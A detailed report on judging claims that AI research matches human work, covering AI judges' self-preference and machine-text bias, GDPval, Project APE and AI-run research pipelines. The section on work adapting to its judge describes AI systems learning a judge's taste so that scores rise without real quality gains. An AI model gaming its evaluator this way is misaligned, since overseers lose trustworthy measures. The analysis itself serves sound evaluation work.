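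Forecasting contests suit questions that nobody can answer yet. Each entrant gives a probability for an event. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. On average, entrants do best by giving the probability they believe.

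Luck has a large effect on these scores, so a forecasting contest needs many questions. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, and one entrant always says 70% while the other always says 60%. On each question, the better forecaster either beats the other by 0.07 points or loses by 0.13, for an average lead of only 0.01. That expected lead would exceed its margin of error only after about 320 independent questions. Events that share a cause, such as several election results on the same night, provide less evidence than the same number of independent events.

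### Research ideas before and after execution

The equivalent test for a research idea is to carry it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang did this in the second of two linked studies. In the first, 49 researchers wrote ideas for studies of language models, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same seven topics, including safety, coding and factual accuracy. In blind reviews, 79 experts rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones.

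For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas. They chose the topics they were willing to work on, and the organisers then assigned them an idea at random without revealing its source. Nineteen ideas came from humans and 24 from AI. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the central method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind, with four or five reviewers per project. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas in both studies.

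| Measure | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution, by 0.79 points overall, but lower on all four afterwards, by 0.56 points overall. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas' final lead is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, and with one average score per project, none of the final differences is significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but leaves open whether the human ideas were better.

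Poorer execution of the AI ideas probably doesn't explain the drop. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The researchers who carried out AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours versus 113, but were more familiar with their topics. They also replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one in six of the AI projects, which made some of those projects less convincing. Excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

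The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before execution, some reviewers assumed the method would work and scored the idea on that basis. After execution, reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and weak experimental design. For most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

Experts had given the first set of scores in blind review. An organiser who used those scores in the correction formula for an AI judge would have rated the AI ideas higher, but that lead disappeared when the ideas were carried out. For research proposals, then, agreement with a human panel is some evidence that a judge is fair, but weak evidence that it can pick projects that will succeed.

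The study is a limited guide to current AI because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model. It also covered only ideas for new ways of prompting language models, which a researcher can test within three months. The final scores were expert opinions about the completed work, not a direct measure of success.

In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) found a related problem in a comparison of 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge that saw only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature didn't prevent this. Some of those rewrites may have been better, but only an experiment could show whether they were.

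### Work without a measurable outcome

Much research never produces a result that a program or an experiment can check. Readers have to judge essays, literature reviews, policy reports and arguments about how to interpret known facts, as well as the choice of what to study. Chandra and colleagues point out that in theoretical physics, a calculation with a checkable answer comes only after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something calculable. Outperforming humans on the calculation doesn't show whether an AI model can do the earlier steps.

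Some of this work has parts that can be checked, such as the factual claims a literature review makes about other papers or the forecasts a policy report may include. An organiser can score those parts by outcome and leave the rest to a human panel, but should report the two results separately, because an argument can be weak even when its citations are accurate.

Carrying out proposed projects would produce measurable outcomes, but it is expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, 43 small projects cost about $114,000 in wages and bonuses, before computing and review. An organiser who can afford to run some of the projects can use their outcomes in place of the human verdicts in the correction formula, provided the projects are a random sample of the proposals. If a laboratory carries out only the proposals its AI judge ranks highest, it will never find out whether the judge was wrong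 to reject the others.

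## Judging claims that AI matches or beats human work

When a claim that AI matches or beats human work rests on an AI judge's verdict, the strength of the evidence depends on which side won. If the judge favors AI work, that bias alone could explain a win for the AI, so the win is weak evidence. A human win is strong evidence because it came despite the bias.

The same rule follows from the score equation, where machine-text preference (M), family preference (F) and own-model preference (S) all add to the score gap G. If none of these preferences is negative, the true quality gap Q is at most G, apart from noise. The verdict then sets an upper limit on the quality of the AI work relative to the human work, but no lower limit.

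In the earlier example of 200 contests graded by both people and an AI judge, the judge chose the AI work 81% of the time when people preferred it and 42% of the time when they didn't. A verdict for the AI therefore multiplies the odds that people would agree by 0.81/0.42, or 1.9, while a verdict for the human multiplies them by 0.58/0.19, or 3.1. Starting from even odds, people would agree with a verdict for the AI 66% of the time and with one for the human 75% of the time.

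The rule fails if another bias in favour of the human work outweighs the judge's bias toward AI. An "AI" label or a famous author's name can have that effect. The rule also works in reverse, so if human graders are prejudiced against AI work, their verdicts in its favour are more convincing than their verdicts against it.

### GDPval's expert graders

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, uses human graders for its main results. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and supplied finished work for each. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human work with AI work without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

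Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. The experts rated its work as good as the human work or better in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure credits every tie to the AI, which makes the model look closer to parity than it was. If the two sides were equally good, the AI's share of wins and ties would be 50% plus half the share of ties. With ties in 10% of comparisons, for example, parity would be at 55%.

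The figure is also less precise than you might expect from the number of comparisons. Each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The margin of error would be about 2 points if all of these were independent, but about 7 if the nine comparisons on each task always came out the same way.

Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Some experts may therefore have known which work came from an AI model. If that made them judge it more harshly, the 47.6% figure understates the quality of Claude's work.

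A win share also doesn't show how badly the losing side lost. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human work. About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. An employer might reasonably prefer a person who never makes such mistakes to a model that wins half the comparisons. The tasks also had unusually complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

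All these results are for 2025 models. Current models are much stronger, so the percentages are out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI also released an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the difference as only 5%.

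The gap in accuracy is probably larger than the gap in agreement, because disagreement among the experts lowers both agreement rates. By the same formula as for the experts who compared research ideas, if two experts agree 70.8% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with such experts 65.7% of the time is right about 74% of the time. The gap in accuracy is therefore about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 for agreement.

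The average agreement rate also includes easy cases. The grader agreed with the experts most often on the weakest models, whose work rarely beat a professional's. GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%, so a program that always chose the human work would have agreed with the experts on roughly 87% of the comparisons involving GPT-4o. The grader is less reliable when the AI and human work are similar in quality, as they would be if AI matched professionals.

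An appendix lists the grader's known faults. The grader agreed less with experts when judging OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to own-model preference. It has no internet access, can run only Python code and has trouble with sounds other than speech. For reasons like these, the researchers marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. The grader also lacks some of the fonts that professionals used, so some human documents display differently on its system than on the author's computer, which could lower their marks for presentation.

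### The same tasks with an AI judge

In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) used the 220 tasks to estimate how much economic value AI models produce per unit of energy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rather than experts, compared the unlabeled AI and human work, and the researchers balanced the order in which the two appeared. They credited AI work that won or tied with the full value of the expert's time at the occupation's median wage, and work that lost with nothing. GLM 5.2 produced the most value of the five models tested, averaging $74.19 per task.

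Under this rule, any bias the judge has toward the AI adds directly to the estimated value. Suppose the tasks are all worth the same, and the judge gives the AI a win or tie in 60% of them when experts would do so in 45%. A quarter of the reported value would then come from the judge's bias.

Zeinali and colleagues found that their AI judge, Gemini, agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 pieces of GLM 5.2's work, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%. The direction of the nine disagreements matters more than the agreement rate. If the judge favoured GLM in all nine, it overstated GLM's success rate by 28 percentage points, but if they split five to four, the error was only 3 points. Two other AI judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, agreed with Gemini and with each other 72% to 77% of the time, but a bias shared by all three wouldn't show up in these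 figures.

Google developed both the judge and Gemma 4 31B, one of the models compared, but family preference is unlikely to explain Gemma's main result. Gemma produced about 2.5 times as much net value per joule as GLM 5.2, so its value would have to fall by about 60% for it to lose that lead. Awuni and colleagues measured family preferences of at most 8.4 points. Subtracting 8.4 points from a model's 40% win-or-tie rate would lower its value by about a fifth.

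Zeinali and colleagues also compared GLM 5.2 with experts who had used AI. It matched or beat them only about half as often as it did experts working alone. The researchers conclude that assisted experts are harder to match, which is plausible. But if the judge prefers machine-written text, that could also explain part of the drop, because assisted experts' entries may contain such text too and the preference would no longer help only GLM 5.2. Human graders could separate these explanations by judging both sets of comparisons.

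### Project APE's economics papers

In Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), AI-written economics papers lose to published ones. The Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich has AI agents write complete papers using public data, which then compete against recent articles from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. The lab's *Project APE* describes a pipeline built around Claude Opus 4.6, with a Gemini model as judge to avoid a model favoring its own writing. The judge compares each pair in both orders.

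In February 2026, Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) reported a 3.5% win rate for AI papers. By April, human papers were winning 82.9% of their matches against AI papers, according to Li's *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which leaves AI papers with at most 17.1%. The AI papers may have improved, but the judge had also changed from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the mix of opponents may have changed too.

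The tournament ranks papers with TrueSkill, a rating method developed at Microsoft. Each paper has an estimated quality, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. Winning raises μ, especially against a highly rated opponent, and σ usually shrinks as the paper plays more matches. The ranking uses a cautious score:

μ − 3σ

A paper with a μ of 25 and a σ of 1 scores 22, while one with the same μ and a σ of 4 scores 13. A paper therefore needs repeated wins to rank highly.

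*Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) reports scores collected on April 13, 2026, which averaged 27.8 for the 41 human papers and 12.3 for the 981 AI papers. Some of this gap may come from differences in uncertainty, because there are so few human papers that each has probably been in more matches than each AI paper. Some may also come from the extra losses the lab records for AI papers that fail checks for fabricated data or for code that doesn't reproduce the results.

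Zampa also gives Elo ratings, which are best known from chess and don't subtract anything for uncertainty. The averages were 1,743 for human papers and 1,263 for AI papers. On the standard Elo scale, a 480-point lead means winning about 94% of the time. The actual win rate was lower, at 82.9%, perhaps because human papers are often matched against AI papers that are better than average.

By the rule, this is strong evidence that the AI papers are worse than the published ones. A preference for machine text would have helped the AI papers, and position bias would have pulled the result toward 50%. But the human papers had already passed selection at leading journals, while the AI papers include most of what the pipeline produced, so the result doesn't show how the AI papers compare with a typical economist's work. Zampa suggests adding unpublished and rejected human papers to the tournament.

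### Ideas and execution

Li tried to explain the human lead by scoring ideas and execution separately for 912 AI papers and the 41 human papers. An AI model condensed each paper's abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words. Two models trained on past publication decisions then estimated the probability that the idea was "exceptional", meaning that it met the standard of the top economics journals. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored the execution from the full text.

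| Measure | Human papers | AI papers | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an exceptional idea | 47.1% | 16.5% | 2.23 |
| Execution, out of 5 | 4.38 | 3.84 | 0.90 |

Li attributes 71% of the total gap, or 2.23/(2.23 + 0.90), to ideas. This share is based entirely on AI scores, with no human referees. The models that scored the ideas had also learned to predict publication in prestigious journals. All the human papers came from such journals, so the comparison favours the human side from the start.

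The tournament results also fit poorly with the 71% figure. Papers' execution scores had a correlation of 0.40 with their tournament rank, compared with only 0.22 for their idea scores. If weak ideas were the main reason AI papers lose, the idea score should be the better predictor. However, almost all the papers are by AI, so these correlations mostly reflect differences among AI papers.

Only seven AI papers (0.8%) beat the median human paper on both idea and execution. About a quarter of the human papers would do so if the two scores were unrelated.

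Gemini also scored the human papers higher for writing, at 4.88 against 4.58, so it may have little or no preference for machine prose over carefully edited journal articles. If so, the human papers' lead would still be good evidence, as long as nothing else biased Gemini toward them.

### Whether the judge remembers published papers

Such a bias most likely comes from the judge's training data. The human papers appeared in 2025 and 2026, but economists often circulate drafts for years before publication. Zampa notes that the judge may have been trained on earlier versions of the papers it assesses.

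If the judge has seen the human papers before, it could favour them for two reasons. They would be more predictable to it, and judges tend to favour predictable text. It might also recognise them as the work of well-known economists. In the test by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, a famous name raised scores by 0.39 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Relative to the length of each scale, that is a little more than half of the execution gap that Li found. The judge and the task were different, so this only shows that the effect of recognition could be large enough to matter.

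Zampa offers some indirect evidence on whether the judge simply prefers familiar topics. He measured how crowded each paper's research area was by comparing its abstract with the 100 most similar ones among 1.67 million economics abstracts. AI papers scored 45 Elo points higher for each standard deviation increase in crowding (95% interval 7 to 83), while human papers scored only 11 points higher (−34 to 56). If the judge simply preferred familiar topics, human papers should have gained as well, so Zampa thinks it more likely that AI agents write better papers in well-studied areas.

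With 41 human papers, the two estimates are too imprecise to establish that they differ. The test also measures familiarity with a topic, not memory of a particular paper. If the judge remembered all the human papers equally well, they would all gain an advantage, whether or not their topics were crowded.

A better test would be to ask the judge, in a separate conversation from the judging, to name each human paper's authors or journal. The lab could then compare the win shares of the papers the judge identified and those it didn't. It could also add comparable human papers whose first drafts appeared after the judge's training ended. If those papers still won about 80% of their matches, memory would not explain the result. To explain the whole human lead, memory and other biases would have to add about 33 percentage points to the human side's win share.

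### Economists and AI agents on one dataset

Serafin Grundl, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, compared people's and AI agents' estimates of how eligibility for DACA, a programme that protects some young immigrants from deportation, affected full-time employment. According to RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), an account by a company that sells assessment software, 146 human teams and three AI systems received the same data and instructions. They did the task three times, first with almost complete freedom, then with a set research design, and finally with both that design and data that was already clean.

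The first of the study's two parts compares the estimates themselves, so it needs no judge. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), the AI and human estimates generally had similar medians, but the human estimates had wider tails. Estimates also varied between runs of the same AI model, and RM Compare reports that they sometimes differed even on whether the effect was positive or negative.

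Nobody knows the true effect, so the estimates can't be marked right or wrong. The spread is still informative, because the expected squared error of an estimate is

(average estimate − true effect)² + variance of the estimates

If people and AI agents have the same average estimate, the squared difference between that average and the true effect is the same for both, whatever the true effect is, so the group with the smaller variance has the smaller expected squared error. Suppose both groups average 3 percentage points, with standard deviations of 2 for the AI runs and 5 for the human teams. If the true effect is zero, the expected squared errors are 13 for the AI runs and 34 for the human teams. If it is 8, they are 29 and 50. The AI runs' error is lower by 21 in both cases.

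RM Compare describes both the averages and the medians as close. Someone who could commission only one estimate might therefore do better with an AI agent than with a randomly chosen team. But this advantage may come from a few extreme human estimates, in which case a typical team could be just as accurate as a typical AI run. If the first term is large, perhaps because everyone relied on the same mistaken assumption, both groups would be badly wrong and the AI agents' smaller variance would hardly matter.

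The second part is a tournament in which three AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each reviewed the same 300 groups of four submissions. Each group had one submission from a human and one from each of three AI systems, and every submission included code and a write-up. On average, each judge ranked GPT-5.4 first, GPT-5.3-Codex second, Claude Opus 4.6 third and the human researchers last. RM Compare notes that the AI reviewers replaced a human panel, so there are no human verdicts to support the ranking.

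Two of the judges were also contestants, but a preference for their own models' work can't explain the whole ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked its own model's work below that of both GPT models, although any such preference would have moved it up. Gemini, which had no related model in the contest, also ranked the human researchers last.

A shared preference for machine-written text among the three judges could still explain why the human researchers placed last. An AI agent can also produce thorough documentation and a long list of extra checks with little effort. A reviewer might reasonably give credit for these, but they don't make the estimate more accurate. The comparison of estimates therefore supports a claim that AI matches human work better than the tournament does.

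### A checklist for parity claims

A reader can assess most parity claims by asking five questions.

1. Who judged the work? Experts, other people, an AI model and a program that checks answers can all give different results.
2. What did the organisers hide? Besides names, a judge may recognise an author's style or remember the work itself.
3. Which model families did the judges and contestants come from?
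4. How did people check the verdicts? The number of comparisons matters, and so do the way the organisers chose them and the direction of the disagreements.
5. How large a lean would overturn the result? For a pairwise contest, this is the AI side's win share minus 50%, with each tie counted as half a win.

Grundl's tournament shows how to answer the last question when the result is a ranking. With three AI submissions and one human submission in each group, the human side's average rank is

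1 + 3p

where p is the average probability that the judge places an AI submission above the human one. If all four are equally good and the judge is fair, p is 0.5 and every contestant has an average rank of 2.5.

Suppose the judge favors AI by just 5 percentage points, so that p is 0.55. The human submissions would have an average rank of 2.65, and the AI submissions 2.45. Over 300 independent groups, the human side would come last about nine times in ten, even though its work was equally good. A last place on its own is therefore almost no evidence that the human work was worse.

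The average rank is much more useful. In the study by Laurito and colleagues, AI judges chose GPT-4's scientific abstracts 17 percentage points more often than people did. A lean of that size would give equally good human work an average rank of 3.01. If the human researchers averaged 3.5, p would be 83%, which is 16 points more than the lean could explain. But the lean might be larger for economic analysis than for abstracts, and human experts would have to grade a random sample of the 300 groups to find out.

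## Relying on AI judges to oversee AI-run research

In AI-run research, an AI judge can decide which ideas the system tests, which drafts it keeps and which results it accepts, often with no person reading the rejected work.

The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete machine-learning papers, uses AI judges at each of these points. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes two versions. In one, the system scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. In the other, GPT-4o decides which experiments to develop further, and an AI judge picks the best one at the end of each stage. In both, the Automated Reviewer scores the finished paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. The judges' early mistakes are the hardest to notice, because a rejected idea never becomes a paper someone could read.

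### The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer

The Automated Reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini to review each paper five times under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and combines the reviews into one decision. Lu and colleagues tested it on human papers submitted to ICLR and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones. They report 69% for papers from 2017 to 2024, which may have been in the model's training data, and 66% for papers from 2025, which could not have been.

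The human figure, also 66%, comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently reviewed about 10% of the submissions. The human reviewers and the AI judge therefore assessed different papers, and they made opposite mistakes.

| Judge | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 52% | 17% |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% |

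Suppose an AI system writes 100 papers, and 10 of them deserve acceptance. At these error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 55 papers, 8 of them deserving. A human committee would accept about 20, 5 of them deserving. The Automated Reviewer could be useful as a first filter if people then read what it accepts. It is much less suitable for giving final approval to results that later research will build on.

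The test also can't show whether the judge prefers machine-written text, because it used only human papers. A judge that added a point to every AI paper would have had the same accuracy. Lu and colleagues nevertheless used the Automated Reviewer to score AI papers, and found that scores rose with newer models and with more computing power. Newer models may do better research, but they may also write more in the style that o4-mini scores more highly. Blind human grades for a random sample of papers from older and newer models would help to separate these two explanations.

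Only three of the AI papers went to outside reviewers, at an ICLR 2025 workshop. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-written but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two fell short of acceptance. Lu and colleagues had selected the most promising work at each stage. The workshop was also less selective than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. Three hand-picked papers are too few to check the Automated Reviewer's scores.

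In *Tech Overview*, Jiang and Ng tested another AI judge on 147 ICLR 2025 submissions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with a single human reviewer's, while two human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.41. That makes it about as good as one human reviewer, which is a modest standard. By the formula used earlier for AI and human reviewers, a judge that measured quality perfectly would reach about 0.64. Jiang and Ng suggest that such tools could automatically measure progress in AI-run research, but they also report no test on AI-written papers.

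### Google's tournament of ideas

Google's Co-Scientist uses Gemini models to propose and rank research hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200 and an AI judge compares hypotheses in pairs. For the leading hypotheses, the judge simulates a scientific debate over several turns before choosing. Google offers researchers a prototype of this "idea tournament", according to its *Gemini for Science*.

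Google Research compared the ratings with accuracy on GPQA diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. This kind of check can show whether a judge tends to prefer correct answers, but not whether it compares human and AI hypotheses fairly.

The tournament did include human work for 15 biomedical research goals. Seven experts set the goals and wrote their own "best guess" hypotheses, which competed with those from Co-Scientist and several other models. Co-Scientist eventually earned higher ratings than the experts. But the judge was part of Co-Scientist, so a bias toward machine-written text and a bias toward its own model's output could both have raised Co-Scientist's ratings. No human panel graded this comparison.

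The experts did grade hypotheses blind for 11 of the goals, but only those from four AI systems. Co-Scientist had the best average rank of the four, at 2.36 (1 is best and 4 is worst). But this is within the margin of error, about 0.7 for 11 goals, of the 2.5 average expected if the experts had no preference. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

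Laboratory tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Experts chose five of 30 highly ranked drug candidates to test against a form of leukaemia, and three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. In a second round with stricter requirements for novelty, one of three drugs had a clear effect. These results show that some of the system's ideas are good, but not how much the ranking contributed, because nobody tested low-ranked candidates for comparison.

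### An expert check on AI-written reports

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss et al., 2026) compared an AI judge with people on AI-written research. An automated system ran small experiments on 40 ideas about language models and wrote reports. GPT-5.5 then compared the reports in pairs. To check its verdicts, the researchers recruited 50 people online. All had a graduate degree or doctorate, and either verified expertise in computer science or a specialisation in AI, machine learning or language processing. Each compared one pair of reports without knowing which method had produced the ideas.

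GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. By the earlier formula, experts who agree 58% of the time each pick the better report about 70% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with an individual expert about 70% of the time, so 68% is close to the maximum.

However, the check covered only 10 pairs of reports, with five experts for each. The 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from 54% to 80%. If the true rate were 54%, the judge's accuracy would be 60% by the same calculation, not much better than chance. The result is encouraging, but it can't establish that GPT-5.5 is reliable enough to replace experts. The check also couldn't test whether the judge prefers AI work to human work, since people wrote none of the reports.

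### How selection enlarges a lean

A small lean matters more when the judge selects a few winners from many entries. Suppose a laboratory receives equal numbers of human and AI proposals of equal quality. The judge's scores for each group follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, but the judge's bias raises the AI average by d standard deviations. If the laboratory funds a share p of all the proposals, the cut-off t satisfies

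½[1 − Φ(t − d)] + ½[1 − Φ(t)] = p

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term is the funded AI proposals and the second is the funded human ones, each as a share of all proposals.

If the judge leans toward AI proposals by half a standard deviation and the top 10% of all proposals are funded, the cut-off is about 1.57. 14.2% of the AI proposals and 5.8% of the human ones score above it, so AI proposals fill 71% of the places. The table shows AI proposals' share for other cases.

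| Proposals funded | Lean of half a standard deviation | Lean of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Top 10% | 71% | 87% |
| Top 1% | 80% | 95% |

With the same two leans, the AI side would win 64% and 76% of pairwise comparisons. A win share that looks modest can therefore come with a much larger effect on who gets funded.

Repeated selection adds to the effect. Suppose the smaller lean has already given AI proposals 71% of the funded places. If all the funded projects produce equally good papers, and a judge with the same lean scores those papers afresh and keeps the higher-scoring half, AI papers make up 79% of the final selection.

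The physics contest run by Liu and colleagues suggests a larger lean than either example. If the human panel was right that the two sides were equally good, the AI judges' lean was well over one standard deviation. A lean that large would give AI plans more than 95% of the places in a top-10% selection. This estimate is rough because it is based on only eight projects.

When AI models write all the entries, a judge's preference for AI work doesn't change the ranking if it applies to them all equally, but it still lets more weak papers reach a fixed pass mark.

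### Work that adapts to its judge

Unlike selection among existing entries, revision can change the entries to suit the judge. In the simulated conference described earlier, AI revision in response to the judge's comments was enough to get every AI paper accepted.

Co-Scientist builds in this kind of feedback. One agent revises the leading hypotheses, and another looks for patterns in the tournament debates and adds its advice to the other agents' instructions. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses earned higher ratings than earlier ones, which Gottweis and colleagues interpret as a sign of improving quality. But ratings would also rise if the agents were learning the judge's preferences.

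A simple model shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a draft's score is the sum of its quality and its appeal to the judge's taste, which vary independently and normally between drafts. A system writes many versions of a draft and keeps the one with the highest score. The expected share of the gain that comes from quality is

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_t²)

where σ_q and σ_t are the standard deviations of quality and appeal. If they are equal, half of the gain is real. Once the system has made the easy improvements, quality might vary only half as much between versions, while style remains just as easy to change. Then only 20% of each further gain is real, although the score keeps rising.

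A laboratory can test for this by having a blind human panel grade a random sample of early and late drafts. If the judge's average score rises by 1 point and the panel's by 0.3 on the same scale, the panel doesn't value most of the apparent improvement. A second AI judge that played no part in the revisions is a cheaper but weaker check. When Gottweis and colleagues had four AI judges compare Co-Scientist's output with other models', all four preferred Co-Scientist's. Two of the judges were OpenAI models, so Co-Scientist probably hadn't just learned Gemini's quirks, but it could still have learned preferences that AI judges share.

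Revision can also narrow the range of research. Artiles and colleagues found that two of the ten ideas from Claude were about interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, but eight of the ten final reports were. This is probably because the models revising the ideas kept returning to a familiar subject, not because the judge preferred it. The judge, GPT-5.5, gave the best average rank to reports from the researchers' own method, and none of those were about interpretability.

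### Finding errors instead of choosing winners

An AI judge's taste does less harm when the judge points out specific errors, because a person can check whether each error is real. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals were correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers, and the rest came from three AI judges with access to the papers' supplementary files and code.

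| Source of the criticisms | Correct | Met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but its correct ones were more often significant. Its overall lead is statistically significant, while the other two AI judges can't be distinguished from the top-rated human.

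The comparison partly reflects how many criticisms each review contained. The AI judges could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine and often included minor points. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test for the AI judges, but it also encouraged them to leave out weak criticisms. The top-rated humans made about twice as many criticisms meeting all three standards as GPT-5.2 did. The scientists could presumably also tell which reviews were AI-written, since the AI criticisms had a distinctive format.

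The AI judges repeated one another much more than people did. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two AI judges, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Some of this difference arises because the AI reviews were shorter. They had about four criticisms each, so if each criticism had at most one match, 21% of pairs means that nearly every criticism had a match in the other review. For the longer human reviews, 3% means that about a quarter did. Measured this way, the gap is roughly threefold rather than sevenfold, but a second AI judge still adds much less than a second person. This fits the earlier evidence that different models make similar errors.

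The scientists' comments suggest how to divide the work. AI judges were good at checking statistics and reading code, which one scientist said took too long to do regularly. They were poor at judging what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that the laboratory CERN normally keeps internal. AI judges also sometimes reported that something was missing when it was in the paper.

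An AI judge can make mostly correct criticisms and still miss most of the problems. Kim and colleagues built an automated benchmark to measure how many of the best human criticisms an AI judge also makes. With a limit of five criticisms, 94% of GPT-5.4's met the standard for correctness, but they covered only 27% of the best human ones. Raising the limit to 15 increased coverage to 42%. When an AI judge is used to approve results, a short list of faults is therefore not evidence that the rest of the paper is sound.

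The 82 papers were also research done by humans. An AI judge may find fewer errors in AI-run research if it would have made the same mistakes itself.

### Funders' rules on AI in grant review

Three major research funders restrict reviewers' use of AI, each in a different way. Liu and colleagues summarise the rules in their 2026 paper.

| Funder | Rule for reviewers | Date of the document cited |
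|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | No generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques | 2023 |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | No uploading of proposal content to AI tools that the NSF hasn't approved | 2023 |
| European Research Council (ERC) | No delegating of evaluative judgement, and strict confidentiality | 2026 |

The NIH rule prohibits AI scoring and AI error-finding. The NSF rule restricts where the text can go, so by itself it wouldn't stop a biased judge that runs on an approved tool. The ERC rule addresses bias most directly, because it leaves the verdict to a person.

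Liu and colleagues argue that their results support such caution. An AI judge could put applicants who write their own proposals at a disadvantage, and others would then learn to write in the style it rewards. This bias would have its largest effect when only a small share of applications is funded, as is often the case in grant competitions. Confidentiality is a separate reason to limit the use of AI judges, even perfectly fair ones.

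The case against a complete ban is that human review also has serious faults, some of which AI judges could reduce. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which one committee rejected about half of the papers that another accepted. In their own study, no human reviewer made 26% of the AI criticisms, and 82% of those were correct. Reviewers who can't use AI would miss these points. The benefit may be smaller for grant proposals, though, because they usually have no finished results or code to check.

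Letting AI judges point out possible errors but not score proposals would keep much of the benefit and avoid the most direct way for bias to affect reviews. Reviewers would have to verify each criticism and use only tools that keep proposals confidential. The AI judge could still favor AI-written proposals by looking harder for faults in human ones. A funder could test for this by giving the judge human and AI-written proposals that a blind panel had rated equally, then comparing how many verified errors it reported in each group.
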